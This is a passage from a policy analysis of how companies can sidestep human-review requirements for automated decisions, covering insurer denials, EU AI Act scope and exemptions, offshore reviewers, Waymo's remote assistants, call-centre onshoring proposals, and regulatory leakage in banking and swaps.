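A minimum review time is the most direct remedy. At the pace of early 2022, Cigna's doctors would have signed 1.8 million PxDx denials a year. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take 150,000 hours and, at an assumed $150 an hour, cost $22.5 million, or $12.50 per denial. Refusing a nerve test saved about $135, so Cigna could pay for the reviews and still save money. But five minutes is too long for a duplicate bill and too short for a disputed cancer treatment, and a doctor can leave a file open while doing something else.

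A requirement to log what the doctor opened would be harder to evade by leaving a screen idle, and it would adapt better to different cases. It should cost little, since Cigna already gave its doctors monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had handled. If a log shows that a doctor denied a claim as medically unnecessary without opening any clinical record, the regulator needs little other evidence that the review was nominal. An opened record is weaker evidence of a real review, because the doctor may not have read it. The lawyers suing Cigna have had to work through nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, whereas a regulator with routine access to logs could find out much sooner whether doctors had opened the records.

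Publishing how often appeals succeed costs even less, but the figure is easy to misread. The suit against UnitedHealth alleges that about 90% of appealed nH Predict denials were overturned and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The widely repeated "90% error rate" comes from this allegation, but people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong.

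Potter reports that insurers across all Medicare Advantage plans denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. That comes to at least 307,000 reversals, or nearly 10% of all denials, compared with 0.18% in the nH Predict allegation. The appeal success rates look similar, but the share of denials reversed differs by a factor of about 50. Insurers should therefore publish the number of denials and appeals along with the success rate. Independent doctors should re-examine a random sample of denials that nobody appealed, without seeing what the software recommended.

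Only a federal rule would reach private employers' self-funded plans. Congress could pass one, or the Department of Labor, which already regulates how these plans handle claims, could try to require that a health professional be involved in first denials as well as appeals. Employers would object to the cost, and some would pay small claims without review. Those patients would be spared a denial that no one had reviewed, though other workers might have to pay higher contributions as a result.

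Medicare Advantage suggests that a federal requirement for human review is not enough by itself. Federal rules already require a physician or other suitable professional to review medical denials in those plans, and in 2024 the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that they cannot end coverage based only on a predicted length of stay. UnitedHealth says its doctors decide every denial individually, but its patients have been in court since 2023 trying to find out what those doctors did. A federal rule should therefore require insurers to keep logs of these reviews from the start.

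## The EU AI Act and decisions made outside Europe

A federal law prevents American states from applying their review rules to most self-funded health plans. The EU tried to avoid a similar gap in its AI Act, which covers companies anywhere in the world if someone uses the output of their AI systems in the EU. Under the Act, a European employer therefore does not escape the rules by sending job applications abroad for software to rank. It could still argue that people abroad chose the applicants, not the software, and a European authority may struggle to make a foreign company obey.

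### What the Act requires and when it starts

The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, which include software for recruiting people or assessing their creditworthiness. Under Article 14, the system's design must let human overseers disregard or stop it, and must help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose competent overseers, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep any logs under its control, and tell people when it uses the system to help decide about them. Under Article 86, someone significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer what part the system played in it. But the Act does not give a rejected applicant the right to have a person reconsider her application.

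Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, so McClune (2026) is a little unfair to complain, in *AI's human in the loop means you*, that nobody explains how to carry out this oversight or how to enforce it. But companies still lack most of the technical standards they need to put the list into practice. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date.

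The EU postponed these duties partly because the standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also cites delays in setting up national authorities. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, six days before the duties would have started. The duties for recruitment, credit and the other listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

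Some software may escape for longer because the Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the cut-off as 2 August 2026, the original start date. If the cut-off moves with the start date, a company could launch ranking software in November 2027 and avoid the high-risk duties as long as it didn't significantly change the design. Few vendors of modern AI leave a design unchanged for long, so this gap should shrink on its own.

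The Commission's guidelines, published in May, are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But national authorities are likely to start from the Commission's reading, so it is the best available guide to which ways of avoiding the rules will work. The Commission plans to adopt a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company.

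### Why adding a recruiter does not help

An employer can avoid the GDPR's Article 22 ban on solely automated decisions by having a person genuinely review each case. According to the European Commission, human involvement "has no effect" on whether software is high-risk under the AI Act, which depends only on the software's intended purpose. Software sold for ranking job applicants is high-risk whether the recruiter studies the ranking or ignores it, so an employer gains very little by relabelling an automated decision as a human one.

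The law firm Ropes & Gray had expected a less strict test. Before the draft appeared, it wrote that classification often depends on whether human oversight is genuine or nominal. It also described a British privacy regulator's report that found many employers believed their recruitment tools only supported decisions when in practice the tools were making them. Those employers would probably have misapplied a test based on the quality of their own reviewers, but they are much less likely to be wrong about why they bought the software.

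Yew and colleagues suggest a more ambitious version of relabelling, which they call a human veneer. The Act defines an AI system as "machine-based" and having some autonomy. A company could argue that software which only advises a person runs partly "on humans" and has no autonomy, so it isn't an AI system and the Act does not apply at all. This is a hypothesis about the AI Act, but legal scholars have argued that companies can sometimes avoid US medical-device rules in a similar way, by placing a doctor between the software and the patient.

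The argument looks weak against the Act's wording. The Act's definition of an AI system covers "varying levels of autonomy" and lists recommendations among the system's outputs, alongside decisions. People can ignore recommendations, so a system can still be AI even if a person is free to ignore its output.

### The exemption for software with little influence

Article 6(3) offers a more respectable way out. A provider can exempt software that would otherwise be high-risk if it does not materially influence decisions. The software must do one of four things:

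- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect departures from past patterns of decisions, without replacing the human assessment
- prepare for an assessment that comes later

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly. Software that checks an applicant's bar membership against an official register or software that schedules interviews can be exempt, but software that scores or ranks applicants cannot. In one of the draft's examples, a background-check tool labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. The tool is not exempt even though a caseworker formally reviews the results, because an employer with many applicants may exclude the high-risk group before the caseworker opens a file.

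It would also fail because the exemption never applies to software that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate matters such as their health, reliability or performance at work. It is hard to see how software could rank applicants by suitability without doing this.

The provider decides whether its software is exempt. It must record its reasons in advance and register the software in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept both duties. A national authority can examine the classification and fine a provider that misclassified its software to circumvent the Act. A false claim of exemption is fairly risky because the provider has to announce it. But a provider that claims its software was never meant for a high-risk use doesn't have to register anything.

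Yew and colleagues expect providers to try this by describing the intended uses of their software narrowly. A vendor could sell a "document assistant" and say nothing about hiring. If a recruiter then uses it to rank applicants, Article 25 can make the recruiter the provider, because the recruiter has changed the software's purpose to a high-risk one. In a precedent from privacy law, Microsoft has declined to give students information about their data, saying their school was responsible for it.

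The European Commission would treat software as intended for hiring if the vendor's marketing or examples promote that use, even if the terms of service exclude it. The same applies to a general-purpose system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything without consistently ruling out high-risk uses. A vendor that wants hiring customers therefore can't avoid the duties through its terms of service alone. But if a vendor excludes hiring everywhere and a recruiter uses the software for it anyway, the provider's duties fall on the recruiter, who may have no means of redesigning the software.

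The AI Act's high-risk list is broader than some American laws. It covers self-employed people who work through platforms, and the European Commission considers that long or frequent suspensions can have much the same effect as termination. Software like Uber's would therefore probably be high-risk, whereas Colorado's Act would probably not cover it.

### How the Act reaches companies abroad

Article 2(1) extends the Act to three main groups. Point (a) covers providers that place an AI system on the EU market or put it into service there, wherever they are based. Point (b) covers deployers located in the EU. Point (c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

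None of these rules depends on where the server is. Yew and colleagues list server placement as a possible strategy, and companies have long tried it. Google tried it against Illinois's biometric privacy law, but the court did not dismiss the case. Under the AI Act, a Belgian employer that runs its own ranking software on a server in Singapore is still a deployer in Belgium. Moving the server does not help the employer unless another company abroad also takes over the work.

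Recital 22, in the Act's preamble, addresses that second step. It describes a company in the EU that contracts out an activity to a company abroad, which uses a high-risk AI system to process data from the EU and sends back the output. To prevent circumvention, the recital says, the Act should apply to the foreign company if it intends the output for use in the EU. "Intended" is narrower than the wording of Article 2(1)(c), under which actual use is enough. The difference could help a software vendor that did not know where its customer's rankings would be used, but not a recruitment firm that had a contract with a Belgian employer.

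Article 22 of the AI Act also requires foreign providers to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they make a high-risk system available on the EU market. The representative keeps the technical documents and answers the authorities' questions. A company that keeps its software abroad and sends only results to Europe can argue that it never makes a system available on the EU market and so needs no representative. Foreign deployers do not need a representative. The authorities may therefore have nobody in Europe to contact at the companies that are hardest to reach.

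### A shortlist from Singapore

Suppose an employer in Ghent advertises a job, receives 400 applications and sends them to a recruitment firm in Singapore. The firm's AI ranks all 400, its staff read the top 40 and choose 20, and the firm sends those names to the employer. The employer interviews the 20 candidates, hires one and sends the other applicants a rejection.

The employer uses no AI when it collects and sends the applications, so the AI Act does not regulate that step. The GDPR already applies, including its limits on sending personal data abroad.

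The Singapore firm becomes a deployer when it runs the ranking, because it is using an AI system under its own authority. The European Commission's draft gives the example of a recruitment agency that "deploys" a tool to find candidates and produce a shortlist, and it treats that tool as high-risk. If the employer uses the ranking in Ghent, the firm has to assign competent overseers, keep logs and tell applicants about the system. The overseers can work in Singapore, since the Act does not require them to be in Europe.

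Who counts as the provider depends on where the firm got the software. If the firm licensed a ranking product from an American vendor, the vendor is the provider, though it may argue that it never intended the product's output to be used in Europe. If the firm's staff paste the applications into a general-purpose chatbot whose maker has consistently ruled out such uses, the firm may become the provider under Article 25.

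A literal reading of the Act would let a firm build an AI system for its own use outside the EU without anyone having to design it for human oversight, but a court would have good reason to reject that reading. To be a provider, a company must build or commission an AI system and then either market it or put it into service under its own brand. The Act defines both marketing and putting into service as things that happen in the EU, so a firm that builds a ranking system and runs it only in Singapore would not be a provider. But this would make the word "providers" in Article 2(1)(c) almost redundant, since point (a) already covers those that supply the EU market.

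### When staff abroad rewrite the result

The firm's best argument is that its staff produced the shortlist, not its software. Yew and colleagues call this arrangement a human wrapper. Only people outside the EU see the software's output. They use it to reach their own decision, which is then sent to Europe. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis and cite no company that has tried it. They acknowledge Recital 22 but doubt that it settles the matter, because it covers an AI system's output, and a person might have produced this list.

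The draft guidelines do not settle the firm's argument either. That argument is about whether the Act applies to the firm under Article 2, while the guidelines explain which systems are high-risk under Article 6. Software with a high-risk purpose can still fall outside the Act if nobody uses its output in the EU.

A simpler weakness in the firm's argument is that its staff read only 40 applications. The software alone eliminated the other 360 applicants, and the employer relies on that result when it rejects them. They make up about 95% of the 380 whom the firm left off its list. However thoroughly the staff reorder the top 40, that doesn't make the 360 rejections human decisions. Reading those 360 applications at 10 minutes each would take 60 hours.

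| What the staff in Singapore do | Does the employer use the AI's output in the EU? |
|---|---|
| Send the top 20 exactly as ranked | Yes |
| Read the top 40, choose 20 and write their own reasons | Very probably, because the ranking alone eliminated 360 people |
| See the ranking, then read all 400 and choose 20 | Unclear, and it may depend on how far they followed the ranking |
| Read all 400 without ever seeing the ranking | No |

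The last row is a legitimate way to avoid the Act, since the software no longer affects anyone. The third row would require a court to decide something new. In SCHUFA, the CJEU read "decision" broadly because a narrow reading would have let companies circumvent Article 22 by splitting the work between them. By the same reasoning, a court could read "output" to cover any list that the ranking shaped. But a recital cannot extend the Act beyond what its articles allow, and a shortlist made by people who really read 400 applications is very different from a machine's output. If they did the work properly, it is also doubtful that the Act's purpose requires covering their shortlist.

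The staff might also use AI for the rewriting. McClune cites a report that several of the hundreds of contractors who grade answers from OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for having AI do the work. If the Singapore staff asked a chatbot to reorder the top 40 and write the reasons, the list would be AI output again, and the employer in Ghent could not tell it from a careful human one without the firm's records.

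A firm could also combine its AI with ordinary software. For example, an AI system could tag each application for skills and seniority, and a conventional program with fixed rules could turn the tags into a shortlist. The firm would then claim that the shortlist came from the conventional program, which is not AI. Yew and colleagues present this as another hypothesis, using labels for video search as their example. Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission would assess several AI components as a single system if they jointly influence a decision about a person, expressly to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a design. The draft does not specify whether this covers a final component that contains no AI. But the AI's tags would still determine who reached the shortlist, and the firm could not claim that the fixed rules involved human judgement.

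### Is the employer in Ghent a deployer?

If the employer is a deployer, the Act applies to it directly under Article 2(1)(b), and whether the output counts as used in the EU hardly matters. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system "under its authority". The employer has never logged in to the ranking software and may not know its name, so it can argue that it bought a recruitment service and that the firm in Singapore used the AI.

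Whether an agency's software is used under the employer's authority should depend on how much the employer controls. If the employer sets the criteria, tells the agency to rank applicants by them and can change the cut-off, the agency is operating the software on the employer's instructions, and there is a fair case that the use is under the employer's authority. If the employer asks only for 20 good candidates, the case is much weaker. For some uses by public authorities, the Act's high-risk list expressly includes systems that others use on the authority's behalf. The recruitment entry has no such wording, but it still covers an agency's software because it applies whoever the user is. It remains unclear whether the agency's customer has duties of its own.

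This test gives employers a reason not to ask how the firm uses software to choose candidates, because the less they know, the easier it is to deny being a deployer. The duty to keep logs has a similar flaw. It covers only logs under the deployer's control, and the firm holds them all.

The Commission could remove much of this incentive without new legislation. It is preparing separate guidelines on how Article 25 divides responsibility between the companies that supply and use an AI system. The guidelines could add that a company is using an AI system under its authority if it orders a ranking or shortlist of people and knows or should know that AI will produce it. A court might later find that this stretches the definition, but until then employers would have a reason to ask how the rankings and shortlists they order are produced.

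### Enforcing the Act against a company with no European office

If the Belgian authority decides that the Singapore firm has broken the Act, it can write to demand the firm's records, but the firm can ignore the letter. The authority can then fine the firm, but it has nothing to seize if the firm has no office, bank account or other assets in the EU. Courts in many countries refuse to collect another government's fines. The authority can normally order a company to withdraw a system from the European market, but this system was never on it. The Dutch regulator had an easier task with Uber, because it could fine the American parent together with a Dutch subsidiary.

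This problem is older than AI. Yew and colleagues quote Robert Litan's 1998 testimony, in which he found it hard to believe that any privacy agency could discipline website operators that moved their servers offshore. They also mention lawyers in Italy and South Korea who lacked the leverage to make American websites remove material about local people. These precedents are only partly relevant, because a recruitment firm needs a European employer to pay it, while a website can attract readers in Italy without any Italian customers.

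That payment is probably more useful to the authority than the fine. Article 99 caps fines for breaching these duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. (The better-known maximum of 7% is for banned practices.) If the Singapore firm has a turnover of €5 million, it can be fined at most €150,000. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, so a firm of this size might prefer the fine even if it expected to pay. If it earns €120,000 a year in profit from European customers and they leave, it loses more than the maximum fine within two years, without any need for a Singapore court to agree.

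The employer in Ghent is therefore the easier target. It has an address, assets and staff whom the authority can question, and it holds the contract with the firm. After the Digital Omnibus, the EU's AI Office alone supervises AI systems developed by the same corporate group as the general-purpose model they use. National authorities still supervise customers outside that group. If the firm in Singapore used a ranking tool built by the developer of the underlying model, the Belgian authority would deal with the employer and ask the AI Office to deal with the developer. The office would then have up to four months to say whether it intended to act.

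An employer that expects to be held responsible for a foreign recruiter's decisions can demand things that an authority cannot easily get from abroad. It can make payment depend on logs of which applications the recruiter's staff opened, and it can require the staff to choose candidates before they see the ranking. A hospital group that hires 2,000 people a year could probably insist on such terms, but a bakery that hires two would have to accept the recruiter's standard contract or find another recruiter. Making employers responsible is harsh on small ones, but it would push them towards recruiters that provide these records as standard, which a recruiter in Singapore could do as easily as one in Brussels.

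None of these duties applies until December 2027, so until then an applicant in Ghent has to rely on the GDPR. If she is one of the 360 people whom nobody considered, the GDPR may serve her better than the AI Act anyway. The employer decided why and how to use her data, so it is responsible for what the firm in Singapore does with it on the employer's behalf. She can complain to the Belgian privacy regulator that software alone rejected her. Unlike the AI Act, Article 22 of the GDPR can entitle her to have a person reconsider her application. If the staff in Singapore had opened her file for 30 seconds, her complaint would be much harder to prove.

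## Human reviewers employed in another country

A company can cut the cost of human review by keeping its software at home and hiring reviewers in a country with lower wages. The human-review rule still covers the decision, but the company escapes the rule in practice if the reviews become a formality and the distance stops anyone from finding out.

The main human-review rules do not appear to specify where the reviewer must be. Article 22 of the GDPR requires human intervention by the company responsible for the data, the EU AI Act requires competent overseers, and Colorado's Act covers the reviewer's evidence, training and authority. Health insurance laws like California's SB 1120 come closest because they require a licensed professional, but a licence governs who may sign a denial and does not necessarily restrict where that person works.

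### What changes when the reviewer moves

Companies employ reviewers abroad mainly because wages are lower. Unity Connect's *Philippine BPO Sector Braces as U.S. Moves to Pull Call Center* reports that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, cited average pay for call-centre agents of about $5,115 a year in the Philippines and $66,809 in the United States. At those wages and 2,000 working hours a year, 100,000 reviews of 20 minutes each would cost about $85,000 in the Philippines and $1.1 million in the United States. The real gap is probably smaller, since Telangana Today (2026) gives an industry benchmark that American agents earn three to five times as much as offshore ones, which would put the offshore cost between about $220,000 and $370,000. Neither estimate includes the contractor's profit or the higher pay of a qualified reviewer.

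Hiring cheaper reviewers abroad could be good for applicants, because the company has much less to gain from faking reviews. By the FCC's figures, cutting each review from 20 minutes to 30 seconds saves a company about $1.1 million at home but only $83,000 abroad. However, the company may be less likely to get caught abroad, and nothing requires it to spend what it saves by hiring there on more time per case.

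Reviewers abroad may see less evidence. If a lender in Lyon lets a reviewer in Manila open an applicant's bank statements, it transfers personal data outside the EU and risks a fine like the one Uber received for transferring its drivers' data. A cautious lender might therefore send only the score and a short summary, which would protect the applicant's privacy but leave the reviewer little evidence for checking the decision.

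Reviewers abroad are also harder to question. An American court can order a company to hand over records that it controls abroad, but it generally cannot force a foreign citizen in Manila to testify. UnitedHealth had to hand over documents about how it managed its own staff. A company whose reviewers work for a foreign contractor may not hold such documents, and could reply that it had never seen them.

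### Waymo's assistants in the Philippines

The best-documented recent dispute about workers of this kind concerns robotaxis. On 3 February 2026, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked seven self-driving vehicle companies about the people who assist their vehicles remotely. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed that some of Waymo's remote workers were in the Philippines. "They provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles," he said, as quoted in SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026).

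The companies then replied in writing. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told Markey that the driverless-truck company Aurora keeps all its assistants in Texas and Pennsylvania. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote in a letter of 17 February that the company has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 cars. About half of its agents work in two Philippine cities and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

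A Waymo car sends a request for help when its software encounters an ambiguous situation. An agent might check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle, and the software then determines whether to follow the advice. This usually takes seconds, and the software resolves most requests before an agent responds. Agents cannot steer or brake the car. Only a senior team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions and dealings with the police. That team can also prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, though Waymo had never used this tool outside training.

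Markey objected at the hearing that overseas staff might act on outdated information, that the arrangement created cybersecurity risks, and that Waymo was trying to replace taxi and ride-share drivers. Representative Buddy Carter, a Republican, wrote to the Transportation Department asking it to investigate (Office of Representative Buddy Carter, 2026). *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) added that Waymo was the only one of the seven with assistants abroad, that those assistants needed only a Philippine driving licence, and that foreign law might govern their work.

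The complaint about delay is fairly weak. Waymo's median one-way delay was 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 from its American centres, a difference of about a fifth of a second per round trip in an exchange that lasts several seconds. Waymo argued that network routing matters more than physical distance. At Motional, whose assistants are all in the United States, information took 300 milliseconds to reach the assistant from the vehicle and 80 to travel back. Delay would matter far more if the agents drove the cars. Tesla's assistants can drive its cars at up to 10 mph, but they all work in Texas and California.

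The complaint about licences is stronger. Waymo trains its Philippine agents on local road rules, retests them every six months and checks their driving records, but Waymo sets the test. An American state can suspend a licence it issued, but not a Philippine one.

Markey also cited a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. The incident undercuts the companies' assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's report does not specify where the assistant worked or what licence they held, so the incident does not show whether the assistant's location mattered.

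Waymo's agents provide safety support rather than review decisions about people. Nobody appeals decisions to them, and the software can reject their advice, whereas a human reviewer must be able to overrule the software. But a company could run a review centre for loans or insurance claims in much the same way. Waymo supervises its Philippine agents through contractors, logs every interaction, and judges agents on correctness and handling time. Measuring handling time makes sense when a car is waiting in traffic, but in a claims office it could create the pressure that Debby Day described at Cigna.

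Employing staff locally did not make companies more open in the inquiry. Waymo declined to disclose how often its cars request help, calling this a trade secret. So did the other six companies, all of which keep their assistants in the United States.

### What Congress did next

In May 2026 a House committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year transport bill. One clause would require remote assistants for driverless trucks to be "physically located within the United States" or its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs On A U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). The clause would probably not cover Waymo's robotaxis, because it belongs to a framework for commercial vehicles such as trucks. The bill still needed votes in the full House and the Senate, and in July NACo (2026), the association of American counties, still described it as a proposal.

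The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) promised a separate bill that would address remote assistants' location, qualifications and delays, and require the companies to report on them. Markey's report found no federal standards for this work, and there still appear to be none. At least one company, Bot Auto, which runs driverless trucks out of Houston, has already committed to keeping these jobs in the United States, according to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*.

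### The right to an agent in the United States

Two proposals on call centres would affect many more people. The U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by a Democrat and a Republican, would require customer service agents abroad to disclose their location at the start of a call or message. Businesses would also have to disclose any use of AI for the conversation. In either case, the customer could ask for an immediate transfer to a person in the United States. Businesses would certify each year to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, whether they had complied.

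The bill would also penalise moving call-centre work abroad. An employer with at least 50 call-centre staff would have to give the Labor Department 120 days' notice before sending 30% or more of a centre's call volume overseas. The employer would then go on a public list for up to five years and, with some exceptions, lose access to federal grants and guaranteed loans. The bill was introduced in July 2025 and seems not to have advanced since. The latest entry on wtfvote.us's tracker page, *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, is the referral to committee.

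This bill offers less than it seems to for someone refused by software. It sets no standard for the agent's training, the evidence the agent sees, or the agent's authority. A customer could ask for a human, reach one in Ohio within seconds, and hear the same refusal read from a screen. The bill requires disclosure only of AI used in the conversation, so a business would have nothing to disclose if software made the decision and an American employee announced it. The disclosure rule might even encourage businesses to divide the work this way.

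The FCC's plan, *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026), is narrower but stricter. It would apply to phone, cable and satellite television companies, including their internet services. They would have to tell callers when a call was being handled abroad and transfer it on request. The FCC also proposed capping the share of calls that foreign centres handle, perhaps at 30%, and requiring foreign staff to be proficient in "American Standard English". Transactions involving passwords, social security numbers or bank details would have to be handled in the United States.

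That last proposal shows how a location rule can interfere with review. The FCC asked whether to bar foreign staff from seeing such information. If a regulator applied the same idea to insurance claims or loans, a reviewer abroad could lose access to the documents needed to find a mistake. The company would have to move the review back to its own country or accept a worse one.

The companies would report their foreign staff's English, number of calls, waiting times and dropped calls, but not how often an agent corrected an error. The comment period closed in June 2026, and the FCC does not appear to have adopted a final rule. In *Reply Comments on Onshoring FCC*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the FCC has no legal authority to adopt one.

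### Is location a good stand-in for accountability?

Supporters of requiring local reviewers have a reasonable case. A court can summon a reviewer in Ohio, a state can suspend her licence, and American employment law covers her if she reports that her bosses told her to stop reading files. Much of what the public knows about Cigna's batch denials came from former employees. A contractor's employee in Manila may have weaker protection and be less sure whom to tell. Regulators can also check where reviewers work more easily than whether they read the files, which requires studying logs.

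But reviewers within a regulator's jurisdiction do not necessarily review decisions well. Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches under the jurisdiction of American regulators, and Uber's reviewers in Krakow worked inside the EU. The burden of explaining its process counted against Uber, and a court could impose that burden wherever the reviewers worked.

The American proposals have stated aims well beyond accountability. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026), Carr complained of confusing service, delays and security risks at foreign call centres, and the FCC's announcement also stressed bringing jobs back. Senator Jim Justice, who co-sponsored the Senate bill, said that it "puts American workers first" (Office of Senator Jim Justice, *Senator Justice, Senator Gallego Introduce Bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America Act*, 2025). Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim for a legislature,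 but it should not count as evidence that the reviews would improve.

Foreign industries see the plans as unfair. Larkin's (2026) *India-Based Call Center Group Pushes Back Against Proposed FCC Rules* reports that Nasscom, which represents India's technology sector, objected that the FCC had targeted all foreign call centres. Tech Pilipinas' *US FCC proposal to curb offshore call centers rattles Philippine BPO workers* reports that the Philippine ambassador has lobbied Congress to exempt the Philippines from the Senate bill. If he succeeded, the bill would cover an agent in Bangalore but not an equally good one in Manila, for reasons unrelated to their work. Trade agreements may also limit such rules.

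The most serious objection to a location rule is that it could leave fewer people in the process. Contact Center Pipeline's *FCC NPRMs Target Near/Offshore Call Centers* quotes a warning that the FCC's plan could hasten "transitions that reduce human roles over time". For human review, the risk depends on the other rules. A company has to pay American wages for genuine review if the law requires it and a regulator checks. But if the law requires only that the reviewer be local, the company can have an employee in Ohio confirm 100,000 refusals at 30 seconds each for about $28,000. This is a third of the cost of 20-minute reviews in Manila, so a location rule alone would favour the worse review.

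### A rule about the reviewer's work

A legislature could instead directly require what it wants from a local reviewer. Reviewers would need the same qualifications wherever they worked, including a local professional licence if the decision called for one. The company would have to keep records, where the regulator could obtain them, of which documents each reviewer opened, for how long, and why they agreed with the software or overruled it. It would also have to make the reviewer available for questioning, by video if necessary, within perhaps ten working days.

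The third part needs a penalty that works without a foreign court. If the company failed to produce the reviewer or the records, the law could presume that nobody had reviewed the decision. This rule would resemble Colorado's presumption, and the penalty would fall on a company that the regulator can reach. The company would then have a reason to require access to staff and records in its contract with the foreign centre.

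| Reviewer | Rule on location only | Rule on qualifications, records and questioning |
|---|---|---|
| Employee in Ohio who confirms each refusal in 30 seconds without opening the file | Complies | Fails, because the log shows an unopened file |
| Qualified reviewer in Manila who reads each file and answers the regulator by video | Fails | Complies |
| Qualified reviewer in Manila whose employer refuses to let the regulator question them | Fails | Fails |

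This rule has weaknesses. Some countries restrict foreign authorities from taking testimony on their territory, so a company would have to avoid placing reviewers there. A contractor's staff may also leave before a complaint arrives, so the rule should excuse a company that cannot produce a former reviewer if the records are complete. A contractor with high turnover could exploit that exception. A company can also manage a coached witness more easily on a video call than in a courtroom, so the records matter more than the interview.

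A local-presence requirement still makes sense for some decisions, such as those that require the reviewer to examine a patient or inspect a damaged house. A regulator with no staff to read logs might also prefer this crude rule because it couldn't enforce a better one. But for a loan refusal based entirely on documents, a qualified reviewer in Manila with the whole file, 20 minutes and the power to approve the loan would serve the applicant better than a hurried reviewer in her own city.

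## Leakage measured in banking, derivatives and carbon rules

Nobody measured a leakage rate in the cases about Uber, SCHUFA, hiring software and health insurers, because regulators and courts had no reason to count how many unreviewed decisions a rule had prevented or pushed elsewhere. Economists have estimated leakage for bank lending and carbon emissions, and have traced where derivatives trading went after new American rules. The reasons some of those rules leaked more than others are useful for thinking about human review, but it would be a mistake to apply the figures to it.

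### British banks and their unregulated neighbours

Capital requirements make a bank fund a minimum share of its lending with shareholders' money instead of borrowed money. Shareholders' money usually costs more, so a bank may lend less when its requirement rises, and its customers may turn to a lender the requirement doesn't cover. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) measured both effects in Britain between 1998 and 2007.

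Britain suited the test because its regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), set a separate requirement for each bank. These ranged from 8% to 23% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, and the FSA revised them from time to time. Because the requirements differed, the researchers could check whether a bank lent less after its own requirement rose, and separate that effect from everything else that changed in the same year.

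When the FSA raised a bank's requirement, it was probably not responding to bad loans, which could have reduced lending by themselves. The FSA's reviews concentrated on management systems and reporting, and changes in loan write-offs did not predict changes in the requirements. The researchers found that a rise of one percentage point in a bank's requirement cut the growth of its business lending by 5.7 to 8 percentage points in total.

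The requirements applied to the 104 banks in the sample that were British-owned or British subsidiaries of foreign banks. The sample's 173 branches of foreign banks followed their home countries' rules instead, typically a flat 8%. The researchers compared each branch with the regulated banks that lent to the same industries. When tighter requirements cut those banks' lending growth by one percentage point, the branch's lending growth rose by about three points.

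Leakage was about 33%, not 300%, because the branches were much smaller than the regulated banks. The average branch lent about 6.6% as much as the average regulated bank, and there were 1.66 branches for every regulated bank. Multiplying 3 by 0.066 and 1.66 gives 0.329. If tighter requirements led the regulated banks to lend £100 million less, the branches lent about £33 million more, and total lending fell by about £67 million.

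The researchers say 33% is probably a lower bound because it excludes loans from abroad and money that companies raised by selling bonds or shares. They also concede that a bank might cut its lending more when only its own requirement rises than when all its rivals' requirements rise too, so a requirement that applied equally to all banks might have had a smaller initial effect.

In a companion paper, Aiyar and colleagues found that some of the extra lending came from competitors, not only from banks moving loans between their own companies. Forcing each foreign bank to operate as either a branch or a subsidiary, but not both, would therefore not have solved the problem. Under a human-review rule, applicants could likewise end up with a competitor that the rule didn't cover, even if a regulator stopped lenders from sending applications to a foreign affiliate.

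### How American swaps moved to London

Derivatives trading shows how quickly business can move when a company only has to change its contracts. The most common derivatives are swaps, in which two parties exchange payments. For example, a company with a variable-rate loan can pay a bank a fixed rate and receive a variable rate, which keeps its interest costs steady. The bank usually passes the risk to another dealer. Swaps therefore have a retail market, where dealers serve customers, and a wholesale market, where dealers trade with each other.

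After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required many American swaps to go through central clearing houses and open trading platforms, and others to be backed by collateral. The main rules took effect from the end of 2012. Trades by the insurer AIG's London office had helped cause a $182 billion bailout, so Congress had reason to worry about swaps traded abroad. But the Act covered foreign activities only if they had "a direct and significant connection" with American commerce or an effect on it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most swaps, had to decide what that meant.

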